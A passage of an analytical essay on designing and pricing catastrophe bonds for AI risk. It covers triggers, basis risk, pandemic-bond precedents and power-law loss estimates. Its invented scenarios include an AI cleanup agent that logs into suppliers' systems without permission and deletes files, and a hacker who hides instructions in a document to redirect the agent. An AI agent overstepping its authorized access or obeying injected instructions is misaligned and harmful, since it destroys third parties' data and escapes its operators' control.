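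A developer's choice is different because some developers are rich enough to need no cover of this size. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, so a $300 million loss would take roughly 0.2% of its cash. At a coupon of 10% to 14%, the company would spend the full $300 million on premiums in seven to ten years, to cover a loss that would occur about once in 50 years under the model. A captive would cost it as little as $6 million a year if the cash would otherwise sit in Treasury bills, and up to $42 million if the company could have earned 12 percentage points more by spending it on chips. Either way, the captive only moves money between the company's own accounts. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, Trout notes.

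The developer has little reason to insure against the very largest disasters either. If a catastrophe causes more damage than the company can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its shareholders lose everything. A bond would give the victims another $300 million, but the shareholders who had paid for it would be no better off. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages a court might award. Trout treats this as one of several reasons developers may take too little care and carry too little insurance. Another is that young companies tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

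A $300 million loss would hurt smaller developers much more, and some could not survive it. They have a better reason to buy protection but less money to pay for it, and a bond's fixed legal and modelling costs would be a greater burden for them.

A wealthy developer might still buy cover if large customers or a law required proof that an outside party would pay claims. The developer could then no longer rely on its own cash or a captive, the two options that can cost it as little as $6 million. It would have to compare the bond with whatever reinsurers or a mutual offered.

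## Defining the covered event and choosing the trigger

The sponsor and the investors have to agree on the trigger before anyone can estimate its probability or price the bond. Sponsors of hurricane bonds can copy wording from hundreds of earlier deals, but an AI bond needs new wording that defines an AI failure and specifies how to measure its size.

An AI-risk bond could use any of five kinds of trigger. An indemnity trigger depends on the sponsor's own losses, a parametric trigger on a measurement, an industry-loss trigger on the total losses of all insurers, and a court-judgment trigger on the damages that courts award. Reti and Weil also suggest a hybrid, which puts money in escrow when monitoring detects a technical failure and releases it once a court finds the developer liable.

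### Two invented events

Suppose an insurer sponsors a $200 million bond to cover its AI losses between $200 million and $400 million, and then suffers two events that each cost it $350 million. A bond that matched the insurer's losses exactly would pay $150 million for each event.

In the first event, a faulty update takes a widely used model offline for 48 hours. Thousands of companies can't take orders or answer customers, and insurers worldwide pay $2 billion for lost income.

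The second event involves an AI agent that a software company sells for tidying up cloud storage. The agent starts logging in to systems that belong to its customers' suppliers and deleting files there. Two weeks pass before anyone connects the cases. The suppliers sue, and the insurer pays $190 million for damage from the first week and $160 million for damage from the second. Insurers worldwide pay $600 million. The agent's underlying model works normally throughout.

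The table sets out how each trigger would work in practice. The payment times are rough estimates.

| Trigger | Who measures | Who attributes the loss to AI | Time to payment | Who could manipulate the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's claims staff, with an outside reviewer | The sponsor, then arbitrators if investors object | Months to years | The sponsor |
| Parametric | A monitoring firm | Nobody, if the clause ignores the cause | Days to weeks | The AI provider or the monitoring firm |
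| Industry loss | A firm that collects loss data from insurers | Each insurer, when it labels its claims | Months to more than a year | Insurers with a large share of the losses |
| Court judgment | Courts | Judges and juries | Years | The parties to the lawsuit |
| Escrow hybrid | A monitoring firm, then courts | Judges and juries | Days to lock the money, years to release it | The AI provider, the monitoring firm and the parties to the lawsuit |

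### Paying on the sponsor's own losses

An indemnity clause for the invented bond might read:

> The vehicle pays the sponsor's losses between $200 million and $400 million from any one AI event. An AI event means all claims under the listed policies for damage that one failure of an AI system directly causes within 168 consecutive hours.

This clause works well for the outage, because all the damage falls within 48 hours and the bond pays the full $150 million. The bond pays nothing for the agent's two weeks of deletions, because the insurer can count only one week of damage, and that week's $190 million is below the attachment point.

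The insurer could ask investors to drop the 168-hour limit and count all damage with a common cause. The bond would then pay $150 million in the agent's case too, but investors would be exposed to claims that surface months later and that the insurer traces to the same flaw. Cyber bonds have the same problem. Pain reports that such time limits work fairly well for cloud outages but poorly for malware and phishing, where losses may take time to discover. Damage that an AI agent causes unnoticed is more like malware damage than outage damage.

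The main attraction of an indemnity trigger is that the payout follows the loss, whatever form the loss takes. Chubb's first cyber bond could therefore cover "any widespread cyber event" (Insurance Insider ILS, *Chubb seeks 100mn coverage for debut cyber cat bond*) without listing every way that computers can fail.

However, investors wait longer to learn what they have lost. *Why Microsoft Outage Will Test Cyber Insurance Policies* (Daly, 2026) describes the complex disputes over business-interruption claims that insurers and forensic accountants faced when Microsoft's email service failed in November 2026. To be paid, a customer needed a policy that covered accidental failures as well as attacks, and failures at outside technology companies as well as its own. The outage had to outlast the policy's waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and the customer had to prove that it had lost income.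 Freight brokers who take same-day bookings by email could probably prove a loss, according to *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026), but most companies seem to have carried on trading.

An AI outage would lead to the same arguments. A hotel chain whose booking agent went down for 48 hours could show the missing reservations, but a law firm whose lawyers had to draft contracts by hand for two days would find it much harder to prove it had lost any income.

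The sponsor can also influence the result. Once its losses pass $200 million, investors pay for each further claim, so the sponsor has little reason to contest doubtful ones. Sponsors can reassure investors by keeping part of the risk. For example, Beazley's Class A notes cover $140 million of a $400 million slice of losses, according to Artemis. Beazley or its other reinsurers bear the rest, so they also lose money if Beazley pays claims too generously.

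### One large event or a bad year

The hypothetical bond provides per-occurrence cover, so the insurer compares the loss from each event separately with the attachment point. Under annual aggregate cover, it would add up the year's losses and compare the total.

Suppose an insurer has a bond that covers losses between $500 million and $600 million, like Beazley's Class C notes. Six cyberattacks in one year cost it $150 million each, or $900 million in total. A per-occurrence bond pays nothing, because no single attack reaches $500 million. An aggregate bond covering the same range pays in full. If one attack costs $900 million, both bonds pay in full.

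Investors in cyber bonds have mostly wanted per-occurrence cover. Pain's interviews with market participants suggest that investors prefer it because they want to be paid for bearing the risk of rare, extreme events, and because routine incidents can tie up their collateral while claims develop. Per-occurrence cover leaves sponsors exposed to a run of medium-sized losses.

All of Beazley's publicly marketed cyber bonds provide per-occurrence cover. Chubb sold the first cyber bond with annual aggregate cover in December 2025, according to Artemis' *East Lane Re VII Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025). The $150 million of notes mature in March 2028, according to the Bermuda Stock Exchange's *Admission to Listing Announcement* (2025). Artemis reported that large cyber insurers had found aggregate cover harder to get from reinsurers than they had hoped. Bury (2025), in *Chubb raises $150mn cyber bond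 agg limit after testing investor appetite*, wrote that investors preferred the slightly riskier aggregate deal, and the notes priced at the low end of Chubb's offered range.

The difference between the two kinds of cover matters more if AI makes cyberattacks cheap. In July 2026, insurers were worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. The investment manager Man Group argued that month that existing cyber bonds' per-occurrence cover and high attachment points should keep investors fairly well protected from turbulence once such models become widely available (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*).

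Man Group is right about one kind of AI-enabled attack. If criminals use AI to hit ten times as many companies, one at a time, Beazley may have very large losses in a year without any single event costing it $500 million. Its shareholders and reinsurers would bear those losses, and its bondholders would get their money back.

The argument is weaker if AI also makes the largest attacks more frequent. The high attachment point of Beazley's Class A notes keeps their modelled yearly chance of a loss low, but that chance would still double, from 0.98% to about 1.95%, if events of every size became twice as frequent. The expected loss would rise from 0.82% to about 1.6% a year, which would still leave investors a comfortable margin because the notes pay a spread of 7%.

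The protection also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose attackers use AI to find a flaw in a popular accounting program and rob 400 companies through it over three months. Beazley would want to count the thefts as a single event so it could collect from the bond, while investors would prefer to count them as 400 separate events. Chubb's aggregate notes avoid most of that argument, but they give investors less of the protection that Man Group described.

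For an AI bond, the outage suits per-occurrence cover because it has a clear start and end. The agent's deletions suit aggregate cover, which would let the insurer add up the damage from both weeks.

### Paying on a measured outage

A parametric clause could ignore the insurer's claims altogether:

> The vehicle pays if at least half of the monitoring firm's test requests to the named model fail for more than 24 consecutive hours. The payout rises evenly from zero at 24 hours to $200 million at 72 hours.

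The 48-hour outage is halfway between the two limits, so the bond pays $100 million. The insurer could have the money within weeks, but it needed $150 million. The bond pays nothing for the agent's deletions, because the model answered every request.

The hard part is the definition of an outage. The Microsoft failure is a good illustration, since people who studied it arrived at different lengths:

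| Measure of the November 2026 outage | Length | Would a trigger of "more than 24 hours" be met? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe disruption, according to the modelling firm CyberCube | About 18 hours | No |
| Customer impact, according to Microsoft's preliminary report | 23 hours 50 minutes | No, by just over ten minutes |
| Whole event, according to CyberCube | About 38 hours | Yes |

The CyberCube figures come from *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026), and Microsoft's come from Hinton. If a $200 million bond had been at stake, lawyers for both sides would have had much to dispute.

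Severity matters as much as duration. Amazon's cloud service had problems for almost 15 hours in October 2025 but was completely unavailable for only about two and a half, according to Artemis' *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber* (2025). Some customers may still have been cut off for more than 12 hours. The words "at least half" in the invented clause cover partial failures, but a provider could manipulate that threshold. To avoid the embarrassment of a declared catastrophe, it could restore a slow service to 51% of users at hour 23. A provider that had sponsored the bond would have the opposite incentive and might take an extra hour over repairs. An insurer is a better sponsor because it can't switch the model on or off.

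Wrong answers from a model are even harder to measure. The monitoring firm could send the model the same 1,000 questions every hour, and the bond could pay if accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for a day. However, a model can keep its score on those questions while miscalculating customers' invoices. If the provider learned the questions, it could also make sure the model always answered them correctly.

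A provider might also retire the named model before a three-year bond matures, so the clause would need to transfer the cover to a successor. Investors would then carry the risk of a model that did not exist when they bought the notes. A one-year term would reduce this problem.

### Cumulus Re, a working outage trigger

Hannover Re's Cumulus Re deals show that investors will buy bonds with a parametric cloud outage trigger, at least in small amounts. Hannover Re raised $13.75 million in 2024, $20 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026, according to Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026). The latest issue is about 0.05% of the catastrophe bond market.

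Each bond covers about a year and pays after a sustained failure at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud in named regions of the United States and, in the latest deal, Europe. According to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026), the 2026 bond sorts the regions into three tiers by potential exposure, with a different payout formula for each. This should help the payout match Hannover Re's losses, because an outage costs Hannover Re more in a region that hosts many insured companies. The bond also sets a severity threshold for each covered service. Hannover Re changed the original 24-hour waiting period in 2026, but the new figure is not public.

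The 2026 investors paid 93% of face value, so they will gain about 7.5%, before any interest on the collateral, if no outage meets the trigger. None of the outages in the first two years triggered the bond, which is weak evidence that the trigger works. A bond with a small chance of paying out each year would probably go two years without a payout even if its trigger were badly designed.

Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services and sells outage insurance, has an unusually large role in the 2025 bond. It modelled Hannover Re's portfolio, structured the deal, and handled its pricing and placement, according to Insurance Journal's *Hannover Re Renews Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond, Structured by Parametrix* (2025). Its analytics arm is also the calculation agent, which decides whether an outage meets the trigger. Parametrix has a commercial reason to please both sides, because it wants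 both Hannover Re and the investors to return next year. Investors can follow an outage on a live dashboard of the covered cloud regions, but the dashboard uses Parametrix's data. In a larger bond, investors would probably want a second firm to check the result.

An insurer could adapt this structure to AI by replacing the cloud regions with the interfaces companies use to reach a few foundation models. The technical work looks manageable, because a monitoring firm can test a model's availability much as it tests a cloud service's. Insurers are also getting used to such triggers. AIG launched its own parametric cloud-outage insurance with Parametrix in August 2026 (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*).

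### Paying on the whole industry's losses

With an industry-loss trigger, the insurer's own claims and the length of the outage no longer matter:

> The vehicle pays if the index firm reports that one AI event has cost insurers worldwide more than $1.5 billion. The payout rises evenly from zero at $1.5 billion in insured losses to $200 million at $2.5 billion.

The outage cost insurers $2 billion in total, so the bond pays $100 million. The agent cost them $600 million, so the bond pays nothing. The sponsor still lost $350 million, as much as it lost in the outage, because it happened to insure more than half of the damage the agent caused.

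Swiss Re's Matterhorn Re bond of 2023 is a precedent from cyber insurance. It begins to pay when industry losses reach $9 billion and pays in full at $11.5 billion, according to Artemis. The firm PERILS runs an index for triggers of this kind. A single insurer would struggle to manipulate the total unless it had a large share of the claims, and it wouldn't have to show investors its claims files.

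Unlike a cyber index, an AI index would need a way to tell AI claims from other claims. When an accountant's insurer pays for a chatbot's invented tax deductions, it may record the claim as ordinary professional negligence. If half of insurers did this, the index would show $1 billion after a $2 billion event and the bond would pay nothing. Differences between policies make the problem worse. Pain notes that these differences already make it hard to design a representative index for cyber losses.

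An index also takes time to settle, because a bond needs one final number and the index firm has to wait for insurers to report their claims. Within a week of the Microsoft outage, published estimates of the insured loss included less than $100 million from CyberCube, $300 million to $500 million from the rating agency Morningstar DBRS, and $700 million from the modelling firm Kovrr, whose range extended to $1.4 billion. The spread mattered little to existing bondholders. The investment firm Euler ILS put the loss at $100 million to $1 billion, well below the level at which cyber bonds start to pay out, according to *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026).

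### Waiting for a court

Court judgments would give investors the most authoritative answer to who caused the harm:

> The vehicle pays the portion between $200 million and $400 million of the amount that final court judgments require the sponsor or its policyholders to pay for harm an AI system caused during the bond's term.

The outage would probably produce no payout. Most of the insurer's losses came from policies that replace the lost income of its own customers, who can claim without winning a lawsuit. Those customers might sue the AI provider, but Leung and colleagues note that providers promise only narrow compensation because they won't accept open-ended liability for what their customers build.

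The agent is a better fit because its victims are third parties who never agreed to the software company's terms and have a reason to sue. If the cases ended in judgments, the bond could pay the full $150 million, though probably years later.

Many companies would settle before that. If the clause counted only judgments, a sponsor that sensibly settled for $350 million would receive nothing, so sponsors might drag out hopeless cases to obtain a ruling. If the clause also counted settlements, a sponsor could overpay claimants with investors' money. An independent lawyer could review each settlement, but investors would have to trust the lawyer's opinion of what a court might have decided.

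Reti and Weil's escrow hybrid tries to combine the speed of a measurement with the accuracy of a court:

If monitoring detects a covered technical failure, the vehicle moves the principal into escrow. The vehicle then pays the sponsor if a court finds the developer liable within five years, and otherwise returns the money to investors.

After the outage, the vehicle puts $200 million in escrow, where investors can't use it. If no court finds the provider liable within five years, the money goes back to investors and the sponsor gets nothing. If the monitoring firm only checks whether the model is online, the agent's deletions don't send any money to escrow. The clause would need another signal, such as a report from a government cyber agency that one AI system had entered at least 100 organisations' networks without permission.

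Reti and Weil consider a combination like this the most practical design for the near future. It protects investors well, because a false alarm delays the return of their principal but doesn't reduce it. The design is less suited to an insurer, though, because the bond pays only if both tests are met. If the technical signal caught 60% of large losses and courts found liability in half of those cases, the insurer would collect after only 30% of its large losses. The escrow makes more sense when the developer is the sponsor and the money is for victims, who at least know that the developer can't spend it before the trial.

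### Deciding that AI caused the loss

Leung and colleagues distinguish four roles that AI can play in a loss. It can be the cause, the tool that somebody used, the product that failed, or merely part of the background. The storage agent could have any of these roles:

- The agent decides by itself that the suppliers' files are clutter and deletes them.
- A hacker hides instructions in a document and uses the agent to delete the files.
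- The agent works correctly, but the software company's code gives it the wrong list of files.
- An employee deletes the files while the agent happens to be running.

Most people would call the first case an AI failure, but not the last. Arbitrators could take a long time to decide the other two, because investors would argue that the second is an ordinary cyberattack and the third an ordinary software bug. The evidence is mostly in the logs of the software company and the model provider, both of which may be facing lawsuits and have reasons to disclose little. An AI bond would therefore need a clause giving an independent investigator access to those logs. The insurer could promise that access only if its own policies required customers and their suppliers to provide it.

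Attribution can go wrong even when the evidence is good. In July 2024 about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and people at first blamed Microsoft, which had a separate cloud outage the same day. The cause was a corrupted update from the security company CrowdStrike, as Artemis recounts. Investigators identified it quickly because the same file had broken every machine. Until then, according to Pain, some investors in cyber bonds reportedly hadn't realised that they could lose money from an accident with no attacker involved.

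Two kinds of bond avoid most of the attribution problem. An outage bond can pay whenever the model is unavailable, whether because of a bad update, a hacker or a flooded data centre. A broad cyber bond can cover attacks, accidental software failures and AI failures together, so that it pays in the second and third cases above as well as the first. The insurer and its investors need to separate AI failures from other causes only if the bond covers AI alone.

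### What a mismatch costs the sponsor

The invented insurer needed $150 million after each event. Its choice of trigger would have made a large difference to what it received:

| Trigger | After the outage | After the agent's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity, 168-hour limit | $150m | $0 |
| Indemnity, common cause | $150m | $150m |
| Parametric | $100m | $0 |
| Industry loss | $100m | $0 |
| Court judgment | Probably $0 | Up to $150m, years later |
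| Escrow hybrid with an outage signal | Probably $0 | $0 |

The chance of such a mismatch is called basis risk. Pain notes that it often worries sponsors because it affects their credit ratings, accounts and the capital regulators require them to hold.

A simple example shows how expensive it can be. Suppose an insurer has a 1% chance each year of a large AI loss. It buys a parametric bond whose trigger also has a 1% chance of being met each year, and which pays $200 million. The two probabilities are equal, but only 60% of large losses set off the trigger. In 10,000 simulated years, the results would be:

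| | Trigger met | Trigger not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | 60 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| No large loss | 40 years | 9,860 years | 9,900 years |
| Total | 100 years | 9,900 years | 10,000 years |

The insurer goes unpaid for 40% of its large losses, and in 40 other years out of 10,000 it receives $200 million that it doesn't need. Investors have no reason to care about this mismatch, because they lose their principal in 100 of the 10,000 years, an expected loss of 1%, just as they would if the trigger matched the losses perfectly.

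The mismatch between payouts and losses should matter a lot to the insurer. Suppose the insurer pays a spread of 7%, or $14 million a year, on a parametric bond. The bond pays out an average of $2 million a year, but only $1.2 million of that comes in years when the insurer has a large loss. If the insurer values only those payments, it pays $11.67 for each dollar of useful cover, compared with $7 for a perfectly matched bond. The parametric bond's spread would have to fall to 4.2% to offer the same value.

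Parametric bonds tend to be cheaper, but perhaps not by enough. Their average multiple is 2.4, a quarter lower than the 3.2 for indemnity bonds, but this insurer would need a 40% discount. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different disasters. The insurer would also get some benefit from payouts it didn't need, and a 25% discount would be enough if each dollar of those were worth about as much to it as 38 cents of the payouts it did need.

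The insurer could instead make the trigger easier to meet. Suppose it cuts the waiting period from 24 hours to 12, and the bond then pays out for 90% of the insurer's large losses but has a 3% chance of being triggered each year. Investors' expected loss would triple, and the price would roughly triple too. Most of the extra money would pay for cover against short outages that do the insurer little harm.

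### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The best-known argument over a parametric trigger concerns the World Bank's pandemic bonds. In mid-2017 the Bank sold $320 million of these three-year bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that transferred the same risk without a bond. The money was for the world's poorest countries. The $225 million of Class A notes covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The $95 million of Class B notes covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases and paid 11.1 points above it.

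The trigger for a coronavirus required deaths to pass a set level, with at least 20 of them in a second country. The number of cases also had to be growing, and twelve weeks had to have passed since the start of the outbreak.

Critics attacked the design before Covid-19. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because very few of the deaths were outside the country. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds would pay too little and too late.

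Covid-19 did meet the trigger. The World Health Organization learned of the first cases on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency a month later. The bonds' calculation agent, the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, confirmed in mid-April 2020 that the outbreak had met every condition on 31 March. Class B investors lost all their principal and Class A investors about a sixth of theirs. The bonds and swaps together provided $195.8 million for 64 countries. Critics pointed out that the money would have done much more good in January or February, when the countries could still have prepared.

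The World Bank defended the bonds by saying it had never intended them to fund the first response to an outbreak. A separate cash fund existed for that, and it had paid for work against Ebola. The bonds were for outbreaks that had already spread across borders, and they paid the maximum that their terms allowed for a coronavirus. All of this is true, but it did little to help countries that needed ventilators in March 2020. The bank dropped its plans for a second issue later that year.

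An insurer could tolerate a twelve-week delay more easily than a health ministry, because insurers normally have other money to pay the first claims. The Ebola case is more worrying for an AI bond. The World Bank required deaths in a second country so that investors wouldn't pay for local outbreaks, and the rule then excluded one of the deadliest Ebola outbreaks on record. An AI bond that required failures at two model providers, or in two countries, could exclude a disaster at the one provider that most of the sponsor's customers relied on.

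### Is the missing trigger why no AI bond exists?

Leung and colleagues write that catastrophe bonds for AI "have not formed because there is no accepted parametric trigger". They reason that an outage, or a provider's decision to withdraw a faulty model, may not correspond closely to insurers' losses.

That description fits the agent's deletions and models' wrong answers well, but nobody has proposed a measurement that would reliably capture either. Reti and Weil suggest triggering the bond when an AI gains access, without human direction, to resources above a threshold. But as a reader of their essay objected, the resources might be in a fund under the name of a person who acts on the AI's behalf.

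The difficulty of designing a parametric trigger is not a very convincing explanation for the lack of any AI bond. Of the 14 cyber bonds that Artemis had listed by March 2026, only the three Cumulus Re deals had a parametric trigger. Beazley and Chubb sold theirs on an indemnity basis, for much larger amounts. If cyber insurers didn't need a parametric trigger, AI insurers may not need one either. The Cumulus Re deals also show that a parametric bond can be sold even if outages don't match losses exactly.

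Leung and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that bonds will become plausible only once enough losses have occurred to persuade insurers and investors that the problem is real. An indemnity bond needs a book of AI policies with claims that someone can model, and such books are still small and young. A parametric outage bond needs less loss history, so a reinsurer could draft one now by adapting the Cumulus Re terms. None has yet done so publicly, which suggests that reinsurers either think their potential losses from AI outages are too small to justify the cost or expect investors to charge too much.

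## Estimating expected loss when the tail is heavy

Once the sponsor and the investors agree on a trigger, they need an estimate of the expected loss. No insurer is known to have paid a billion dollars for an AI failure, so a modeller has to extrapolate from smaller losses. The estimate depends heavily on how fast losses become rarer as they get larger.

### From a tail to an expected loss

The usual model for very uneven losses is the Pareto distribution, or power law. Under a power law, a loss ten times as large is always 10^α times as rare, where α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. The larger loss is 100 times as rare if α is 2, but only about six times as rare if α is 0.8.

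Let λ be the average number of losses a year above some starting size m. Then

yearly rate of losses above x = λ × (m ÷ x)^α.

Suppose an insurer has an AI loss above $100 million once in ten years on average, so λ is 0.1 and m is $100 million. A loss above $1 billion then comes once in 100 years if α is 1, and once in 1,000 years if α is 2.

Now suppose a bond covers this insurer's losses from a = $1 billion to b = $2 billion. Imagine cutting the $1 billion of principal into 1,000 slices of $1 million each. Investors lose the bottom slice whenever a loss passes $1 billion, and the top slice only when a loss reaches $2 billion. The expected loss on each slice is the yearly rate of losses that reach it, so the expected loss on the whole bond is the average of those rates across the layer:

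expected loss = [1 ÷ (b − a)] × ∫ λ (m ÷ x)^α dx, with x running from a to b.

For any α except 1, the integral gives

expected loss = λ × m^α × (b^(1−α) − a^(1−α)) ÷ [(1 − α)(b − a)].

When α is exactly 1, it gives λ × m × ln(b ÷ a) ÷ (b − a). In the example that is 0.1 × 100 × 0.693 ÷ 1,000, or 0.69% a year. (The formula treats a yearly rate as a probability, which is accurate enough for events this rare.)

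| Tail index α | Yearly chance of a loss above $1bn | Yearly chance of a loss above $2bn | Chance that a triggered bond loses everything | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.025% | 25% | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | 0.32% | 0.11% | 35% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 0.50% | 50% | 0.69% |
| 0.8 | 1.58% | 0.91% | 57% | 1.18% |

The expected loss is almost 24 times as high in the last row as in the first, even though both rows assume the same number of losses above $100 million. Most of that difference comes from extrapolating from $100 million to $1 billion. If both rows instead assumed that losses above $1 billion came once a century, the expected loss would be 0.50% with α at 2 and 0.74% with α at 0.8. A reliable estimate of how often losses reach the attachment point would therefore help investors much more than a precise value of α.

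A heavier tail also makes a triggered bond more likely to lose everything. The probability that a triggered bond loses all its principal is the exhaustion probability divided by the attachment probability, or (a ÷ b)^α, which is 2^−α for this layer. If α is 2, 25% of losses that reach $1 billion also reach $2 billion, and investors in a triggered bond lose 50% of their principal on average. If α is 0.8, those figures rise to 57% and 74%.

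### When nobody knows the tail index

Suppose the modeller has no reason to prefer any of the four values of α and gives each a weight of one quarter. The investor then needs the average of the four expected losses, which is 0.53%. Averaging the four values of α first and putting the result, 1.325, into the formula would give 0.29%, which is too low.

The two answers differ because expected loss rises steeply as α falls, so the heavier tails raise the estimate more than the lighter ones lower it. The two heaviest tails contribute 89% of the total. New evidence that ruled out an α of 0.8 would lower the estimate to 0.31%, while evidence that ruled out an α of 2 would raise it to 0.69%.

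Uncertainty about λ has no such effect, because expected loss is proportional to λ. If λ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the estimate is the same as if λ were known to be 0.1.

The increase from 0.29% to 0.53% is part of the expected loss, before investors add any charge for distrusting the model. But it depends on the weights, and a sponsor that wanted a low number could put most of the weight on the lightest tail. Investors should therefore ask how the modeller chose the weights.

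### An infinite mean and a finite price

If α is above 1, the average size of a loss above m is α × m ÷ (α − 1). In the example, that is $200 million when α is 2, $300 million when α is 1.5, and $1.1 billion when α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) defend models with an infinite mean on the grounds that they often fit the data better than models with a finite mean. An infinite mean seems impossible because there is only so much money in the world, and they illustrate this difficulty with the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

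A cap on the winnings removes the paradox. If the casino can pay no more than $1,048,576, the prize for 20 tosses, the expected winnings are only $21.

A catastrophe bond has the same kind of cap, because investors can lose only their principal. The formula for the layer stops at b, so it gives a finite answer for every α. Someone must still bear the losses above the layer. The next table breaks down the expected yearly cost of losses above $1 billion in the example.

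| Part of the loss | α = 2 | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn to $2bn, paid by the bond | $0.5m | $1.9m | $6.9m | $11.8m |
| $2bn to $50bn | $0.5m | $3.6m | $32m | $82m |
| Above $50bn | $0.02m | $0.9m | Infinite | Infinite |

When α is 1, the layers from $1 billion to $2 billion, $2 billion to $4 billion, and $4 billion to $8 billion all have the same expected loss. Each further doubling adds the same amount again, so the expected total loss is infinite. A modeller can make the total finite by setting a maximum loss or by making the tail thinner beyond a certain point, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes. The choice of maximum matters greatly to whoever bears the losses above $2 billion, but it doesn't change the bond's expected loss as long as the maximum is above $2 billion.

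An insurer's maximum possible loss is sometimes below the top of the bond's layer. Every insurance policy has a limit, so an insurer with 60 AI policies of $25 million each can't owe more than $1.5 billion. If α is 1, that ceiling reduces the bond's expected loss from 0.69% to 0.41%. The insurer should sponsor a smaller bond, because the top half of the layer can never pay out.

An insurer with a larger book has to cover losses above $2 billion from its own capital and any other reinsurance. It can't count on growth to spread them, since *Sustaining Capital-Boosted Cyber Reinsurance Markets Using CAT Bonds* (Pal, Nag and colleagues, 2025) reports that pooling even independent infinite-mean risks doesn't help a reinsurer. If the insurer fails, its customers and the people they harmed go partly unpaid. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that a developer's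 solvency limits its liability in the same way. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that, which would leave most of the largest losses to governments.

Society as a whole has no exhaustion point. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) addresses this situation with its "dismal theorem." The theorem concerns a society that doesn't know how severe climate change could be. The society learns from each new observation, but never enough to put a narrow bound on the damage, and the remaining uncertainty makes the tail of its forecast heavier. If people also value an extra dollar more and more as they approach ruin, the expected benefit of avoiding catastrophe can grow without limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer.

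Weitzman's mechanism also applies to a bond, but much more weakly. Uncertainty about the tail raised the estimated expected loss in the example from 0.29% to 0.53%, but investors cannot lose more than their principal. A government that guaranteed every AI loss above $50 billion would have no such cap, so its problem would be closer to the one Weitzman described. It could learn little about its own exposure from the price of an AI bond, because two risks with the same expected loss between $1 billion and $2 billion can differ enormously above $2 billion.

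### Tail indices for cyber and operational losses

No estimate of α based on insured AI losses appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from cyber losses and from operational losses, the banking term for losses from failed systems, processes and people.

The Hill estimator is a common way to estimate α. If an insurer's five largest losses are $100 million, $150 million, $200 million, $400 million and $1 billion, the estimator divides each of the four larger losses by the smallest and averages the natural logarithms of the results. The average is 1.20, and α is one divided by that, or 0.84. If the largest loss had been $500 million, α would be 0.98, and if it had been $3 billion, 0.68. The bond's expected loss would be 0.74% with the $500 million loss and 1.62% with the $3 billion loss, so the size of a single event can more than double the estimate.

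Real studies use more than five losses. Chen and Wang mention a rough rule of using the largest 1% to 5% of the sample. A smaller share leaves few losses to fit, while a larger one brings in ordinary losses that may not follow a power law. The main alternative, peaks over threshold, fits a related curve to all losses above a certain size, which the analyst still has to choose. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) connects modelling choices like these to mispriced cyber insurance.

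Chen and Wang cite a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli of bank losses collected by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. It found values of α from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two of those were statistically distinguishable from 1.

Most estimates of α for cyber losses are lower. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) extracts cyber losses from an operational-risk database and uses the peaks-over-threshold method to separate extreme losses from "cyber risks of daily life". Chen and Wang put α at 0.6 to 0.7, based on this study and a related one.

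*Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of 132,126 cyber events from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 had a known dollar loss and enough information about the company. Hill estimates for these pointed to infinite means across most industries and types of incident. The category most like an AI malfunction is probably "IT processing errors", which includes software bugs. It contained only 39 events, with an average loss of $86 million and a median of $2.6 million.

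Not every dataset gives such a heavy tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) studied cybercrime complaints, 87% of which concerned fraud. Its results correspond to an α of about 1.2, which implies a finite mean.

These studies mostly measure what an incident cost one organisation. A bond investor needs to know what one event costs an insurer across all its customers. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this by searching cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims. It used a language model to sort the claims and found more than 150 such events. Four were known catastrophes, including the CrowdStrike crash and the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, and all four were among the ten largest.

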